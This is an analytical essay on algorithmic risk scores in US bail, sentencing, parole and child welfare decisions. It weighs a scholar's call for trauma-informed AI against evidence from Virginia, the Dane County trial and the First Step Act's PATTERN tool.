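Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores for some felony sentences in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, the scores were meant to keep low-risk people out of jail and prison. A score below a fixed cut-off led to a recommendation for an alternative punishment. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical, so any sharp difference in their sentences probably comes from the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

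That affects people's liberty, but judges gave an alternative punishment to fewer than half of those for whom the tool recommended one. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change, and found no overall effect on how many nonviolent offenders were locked up or for how long. Judges had become harsher with people who scored high and more lenient with people who scored low. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

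Judges still used their discretion to treat young defendants more leniently than the scores recommended. Young people got high scores because youth strongly predicts arrest, but judges have traditionally seen it as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the scores, young defendants' chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation, it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

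Atkinson and Casagrande's review needs qualifying where it describes longer sentences for Black defendants in Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial gaps across the state, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. The gap did grow in the courts where judges responded most to the scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the paper, again reports that discretion played a large role and that public safety did not detectably improve.

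The evidence from Dane County, Wisconsin, is stronger because it comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge received the scores and a bail recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the assignment used case numbers, which a court employee gave out in order. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job and family. The judge could demand cash bail or release the defendant on a signature alone.

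In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. They could work out what the tool would have recommended even in cases where the judge never saw its recommendation.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 70% | 76% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge did not require it | 21% | 17% |
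| Judge required cash bail, tool did not recommend it | 9% | 7% |

Judges agreed with the recommendation about 6 percentage points more often when they saw it. The overall share of people required to post cash bail was 25% without the recommendation and 26% with it. Seeing the recommendation did not make judges' decisions more accurate.

One result does support Cummings's complaint that these tools overestimate risk. When the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that automatically following its recommendations would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a crime if released. In Dane County, human discretion seems to have protected defendants from some of the tool's overestimates of risk.

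In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report similar final results from the trial, with modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, judges released 45% on a signature when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. But new criminal activity was almost the same in the two halves of the trial, at 28% with the scores and 27% without. The researchers also found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Their best guess is that the tool did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well, and that bail conditions changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

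Parole boards can also disregard scores. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) examined parole denials in New York and found that commissioners sometimes refused people with low COMPAS scores. In 90% of the sampled interviews, the original crime was at least part of the reason for denial. Cummings is right that scores can influence decisions about liberty, but "extraordinary" is too strong a word for their influence in Virginia, in Dane County or on New York's parole board.

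It fits Louisiana much better. A law there gives an algorithm much of the parole board's power and bars thousands of prisoners from a chance of early release, according to ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a “moderate risk”* (2025). Calvin Alexander, the prisoner in the title, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken courses in anger management and a trade, signed up for drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record leading up to his hearing, but his "moderate" score made him ineligible for parole.

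Legislators gave the score this power, and they could give the same power to a simple published formula. ProPublica also reports that the Louisiana algorithm focuses on factors that prisoners cannot change. With the report Cummings wants, Alexander could learn exactly why he was ineligible, but he would still need the legislature to change the law unless the report revealed a mistake in his record.

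## Her proposal: trauma-informed and rehabilitation-focused AI

Cummings wants courts, prisons and police forces to use "trauma-informed" AI. In health and social care, where she worked as a counsellor, the term describes services whose staff take into account the harm people have suffered and try not to add to it. She told the UVA School of Data Science that she is committed to a "justice-oriented and trauma-informed approach" to data. In interviews, she repeatedly says that data carry a memory of past injustice and that automated decisions can injure people again.

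Cummings said on Partnering Leadership that data keep the memory of every good and bad decision, so anyone who builds on historical data will repeat some of the painful ones. *If we want AI to work fairly* (Cardinal News, 2024) quotes her describing a memory "fraught with trauma and pain". In her slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she calls this "data trauma" and illustrates it with scenes from the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

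This memory is literal in a court file, where an arrest from a police sweep fifteen years ago can still add points to a man's risk score. Her argument here largely repeats her charge of racism in old data, but she also wants developers who use such records to ask whom earlier analyses helped and hurt, and to publish the limits of their models.

### Robert Williams and Allegheny County

Her main example of new harm is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a theft of watches. Cummings stressed the trauma to his wife and children, who were at home when the police came, and the difficulty of explaining his absence from work. Her account is broadly accurate, though she put his detention at more than 15 hours and the police held him for about 30.

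Williams sued, and under a 2024 settlement Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists his case as having full access and a successful outcome, and Eric Loomis's as having no access and a refusal.

Her other example is a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. She described parents with disabilities who took their dehydrated daughter to hospital and then lost custody of her. She said that disability had become "a data point for irresponsibility" and that, according to an algorithm, the parents were no longer worthy of caring for their child.

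That overstates what the tool does. The county uses it to score reports of suspected neglect from 1 to 20, which helps staff decide which ones to investigate. Caseworkers and a judge decide whether to remove a child, and it isn't publicly known whether the score affected this family. Cummings also presents the tool as a vendor's black box, although university researchers built it and published their methods. She has a better case on secrecy towards parents, because the county does not tell families their scores.

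Neither example involves a score that a court uses for bail, sentencing or parole. An alibi can disprove a facial recognition match because the match concerns a past event, whereas nobody can disprove a 50% chance of arrest. But a false positive from a court's risk score can also harm people who never appear in the data, as in Williams's case. If a judge wrongly keeps a parent in jail, the parent may lose a job, and the children lose the parent for a while. The Allegheny tool is more like the courts' tools, since it also turns government records into a score, and people who depend on public services leave more of those records.

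### Hardship as a need

Her central practical idea is that officials should use data on poverty and social exclusion to find where people need help, and should not count them towards a risk score. She told the Carnegie Council that such data show communities "in need of resources" and of educational and psychosocial support, yet cities respond by sending police. She was talking about software that predicts where crime will happen, and she has not publicly worked out how to apply the idea to an individual defendant.

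Police have arrested Daniel, a hypothetical defendant, for shoplifting. He has been sleeping on friends' sofas, is addicted to opioids and has missed three appointments with his probation officer. The table shows two ways to read his file.

| Fact in the file | Risk score | Needs assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed address | 2 points | Find him a room and a reliable way to receive court notices |
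| Opioid addiction | 2 points | Offer a medical assessment and treatment |
| Three missed appointments | 3 points | Ask why he missed them |

Daniel's 7 points give him the label "high" and a recommendation that he wait for trial in jail. The needs assessment shows that two of the three letters about his appointments went to a flat he had already left, which the score leaves out. Some of his points therefore reflect the probation office's outdated address for him. A text message might do more than jail to get him to court.

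But the facts may still predict what Daniel will do. Deleting his addiction from the score would not make him more likely to turn up, and the judge has to decide today, while finding him a room may take months. Cummings's idea is therefore more convincing as advice about responding to risk than about measuring it. A judge can accept that Daniel will probably miss his hearing and still order a reminder and a lift to court. That only works if the county pays for these and his treatment.

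### The uses she favours

Several of the uses Cummings supports apply prediction to people with power. She favours early-warning systems that identify violent police officers so that departments can get them treatment and "save these officers from themselves". These systems also score people by risk, and they would wrongly flag some officers who would never hurt anyone. She accepts them, apparently because the officer gets help and the public gets protection. At the Carnegie Council she also called for technology aimed at white-collar crime and corruption. Elsewhere she has suggested using virtual reality to train officers to recognise their own bias.

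Her most developed project is the Digital Force Index, which she described on Partnering Leadership as still in progress. It would score communities by how much surveillance technology the police use there. An earlier University of Virginia account calls what seems to be the same project the "algorithmic force score". Two graduate students, Sarah Adams and Claire Setser, built the first model in 2021, and the team planned an application that would track technologies by police force and zip code. Fine-tuning and testing were still to come. The team does not appear to have released the index.

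Cummings hopes the index of surveillance will help police see whether their technology reduces crime. She said, without giving figures, that large amounts of it do not. The index alone could not settle the question, because cities may buy more cameras for areas where crime is already high. Comparing crime in areas before and after they got cameras would be more informative. The index would still help residents find out what technology the police use.

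She has much less to offer on rehabilitation and reentry (the return to life outside prison). Her 2023 slides contain no proposal on either. When the host of Pondering AI asked her in 2021 about therapeutic jurisprudence, the study of how legal processes affect people's wellbeing, she talked about mindfulness, authenticity and moral imagination.

Her clearest suggestion came in 2026 on the same podcast, Pondering AI, where she spoke of "immersive justice" for people who leave prison after decades and are mentally still in the year they went in. The host did not ask for details, and Cummings gave none. A prisoner could, for example, use virtual reality to practise paying by phone or applying for a job online, but she did not say whether she had this in mind or why it would work better than a few days out with a mentor.

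### The First Step Act as a test

The federal prison system already combines risk scores with rehabilitation. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners earn time credits by taking part in approved programmes and activities. The credits can move them to a halfway house or home confinement sooner, or end their prison term early, as BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026) explains. According to the Department of Justice, the Federal Bureau of Prisons uses one assessment, PATTERN, to track a prisoner's risk and another, SPARC-13, to identify the treatment and programmes the prisoner needs.

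PATTERN adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programmes. It has separate scales for men and women, each with one version for any recidivism and one for violent recidivism. On the men's scale for any recidivism, scores up to 5 are "minimum" risk, 6 to 39 "low", 40 to 54 "medium" and 55 or more "high".

Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in programmes, or 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments. The law also generally requires a minimum or low rating before prisoners can use the credits, so the risk score affects both how much credit they earn and whether they benefit from it.

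The latest official findings on PATTERN's accuracy come from the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The Act calls for a yearly review, but this was still the newest one on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page in January 2026. Two consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, calculated scores for 40,293 people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year. They counted any new arrest or return to federal custody, excluding most traffic offences.

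| Men's general risk level at last assessment | Share with a new arrest or return to custody within three years |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 10% |
| Low | 31% |
| Medium | 59% |
| High | 78% |

If someone picked one man who reoffended and one who did not, the reoffender would have the higher score about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The violence scale also ranks people well, but it raises many false alarms. Only 32% of the men it placed at medium or high risk were arrested for a violent offence within three years.

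The review also found that PATTERN's general scales overpredict risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people, who were less likely to reoffend than white people with the same score. This supports Cummings better than the COMPAS figures from Broward County, which showed the opposite pattern. A Black man with 40 points may be no riskier than a white man with 38, but he is rated "medium" and loses his chance of the extra credits.

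The comparison is relative, so it does not show that PATTERN overstates these groups' absolute risk. Because the comparison counts arrests, any racial bias in policing would make the true overprediction larger than the review could measure. The Justice Department has moved the cut-offs, which reduced the racial effect but did not remove it. In 2023 the Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on convictions, but the consultants did not know when it would be ready.

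PATTERN only partly follows Cummings's central idea. SPARC-13 treats addiction as a need, but PATTERN also counts drug treatment status in its risk score. A prisoner can improve his rating by finishing treatment, which gives him a reason to enrol if the prison has a place for him. Of the people in the review, 57% had a recorded need for drug treatment but had completed none, and 45% had completed no general programme. They left prison soon after Congress passed the Act, so the figures may be better now.

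Men's general scores fell by an average of 7.5 points between their first and last assessments, and ageing accounted for only about a third of that drop. About 36% of the men who dropped to a lower risk level reoffended within three years, compared with 47% of those who stayed at the same one. This does not prove that the programmes worked, because men already determined to change may have been more likely to complete them.

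The Bureau has also failed to deliver much of the promised reward. BOP Reform's *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* (2026) cites an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The audit covered 29,934 people who had earned enough credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement between March and December 2024. The Bureau did not apply all the credits for 71% of them, a problem that a fairer formula would have done little to fix. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a dedicated office to manage the credits and expand programmes.

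### Two objections to rehabilitative scoring

Alex Chohlas-Wood told the UVA Law panel that risk assessments suit a court that wants to prevent reoffending, but are "a pretty poor tool" for rehabilitation. He did not elaborate, but one reason is that a risk score estimates what will happen to a person, while a treatment provider needs to know what would change that outcome.

Suppose a county has 100 treatment places and two groups of 100 defendants. Treatment would cut the rearrest rate from 60% to 55% in the first group, and from 40% to 20% in the second. If the county filled its places by risk score, it would choose the first group and prevent five rearrests instead of twenty. To learn how much treatment helps each group, it would have to compare people who received treatment with similar people who did not. PATTERN's accuracy figures, however good, do not measure this effect.

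Jessica Eaglin's objection is more troubling for Cummings because it concerns the effects of the help itself. Supporters often justify risk tools as a way to find people who would benefit from rehabilitation. Eaglin told the panel that in practice the tools may single people out for more surveillance, sometimes through well-meant drug courts and treatment programmes. Meanwhile, governments cut services in the communities that need them most, so people have to enter the justice system to get help.

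Daniel's case shows how this could happen. Suppose he has a 90% chance of getting to any one appointment. If he has six before his trial, he has a 53% chance of keeping them all. If the judge adds weekly treatment sessions, bringing the total to 26, that chance drops to 6%. If a missed session can send him to jail, the needs assessment may have raised his chance of going there more than the risk score did.

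Cummings has part of an answer. At the Carnegie Council she said the right interventions "may not be law enforcement interventions", which suggests that a clinic or housing office should provide them. For Daniel, that would mean voluntary treatment, with no report to the judge if he stopped going. Under the First Step Act, by contrast, the prison assesses the need, provides the programme and controls the reward. Eaglin might still not be satisfied. In a later essay on the legacy of the 2014 protests against police violence in Ferguson, Missouri, she warns against focusing on particular technologies while neglecting the social and legal structures that sustain racial inequality.

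### What a full proposal would need

Cummings does not say which facts a trauma-informed tool would use, who would see its results or how a court would know whether it had worked. She also has not described a trial of such a tool. Without these details, a vendor could call almost any product trauma-informed.

Others have defined the term more fully than Cummings. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration calls an organisation trauma-informed if its staff understand how common trauma is, recognise the signs, follow good practice and try not to traumatise people again. Computing researchers have adapted the agency's approach into six principles for technology: safety, trust, peer support, collaboration, enablement and intersectionality.

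A parole board could turn these principles into rules that an outsider could check. For trust, it could tell prisoners in advance what a questionnaire records and who will read it, in addition to giving the reasons that Cummings already demands. For enablement, it could set a deadline for correcting mistakes, which Glenn Rodríguez never had. For collaboration and peer support, former prisoners could help design the questionnaire and guide people through it. Safety might mean delivering a refusal in person, with someone there to help. For intersectionality, the board would check error rates for groups such as Black women with disabilities, as well as for each race and sex separately.

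The same researchers warn that asking people to disclose or prove their trauma can itself harm them. This matters for any needs assessment in a court, because a prosecutor might later read the answers. Daniel should be able to get a room without having to tell a probation officer about his childhood.

A county could test Cummings's idea with a randomised trial, as Dane County did with the Public Safety Assessment. It would offer half the eligible defendants voluntary help with housing, treatment and transport, and handle the rest as usual. If 30% of defendants normally miss a court date, the trial would need about 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 20%. The county should also count days in jail and penalties for missed appointments, because a programme could reduce new arrests while sending more people to jail for breaking its rules.
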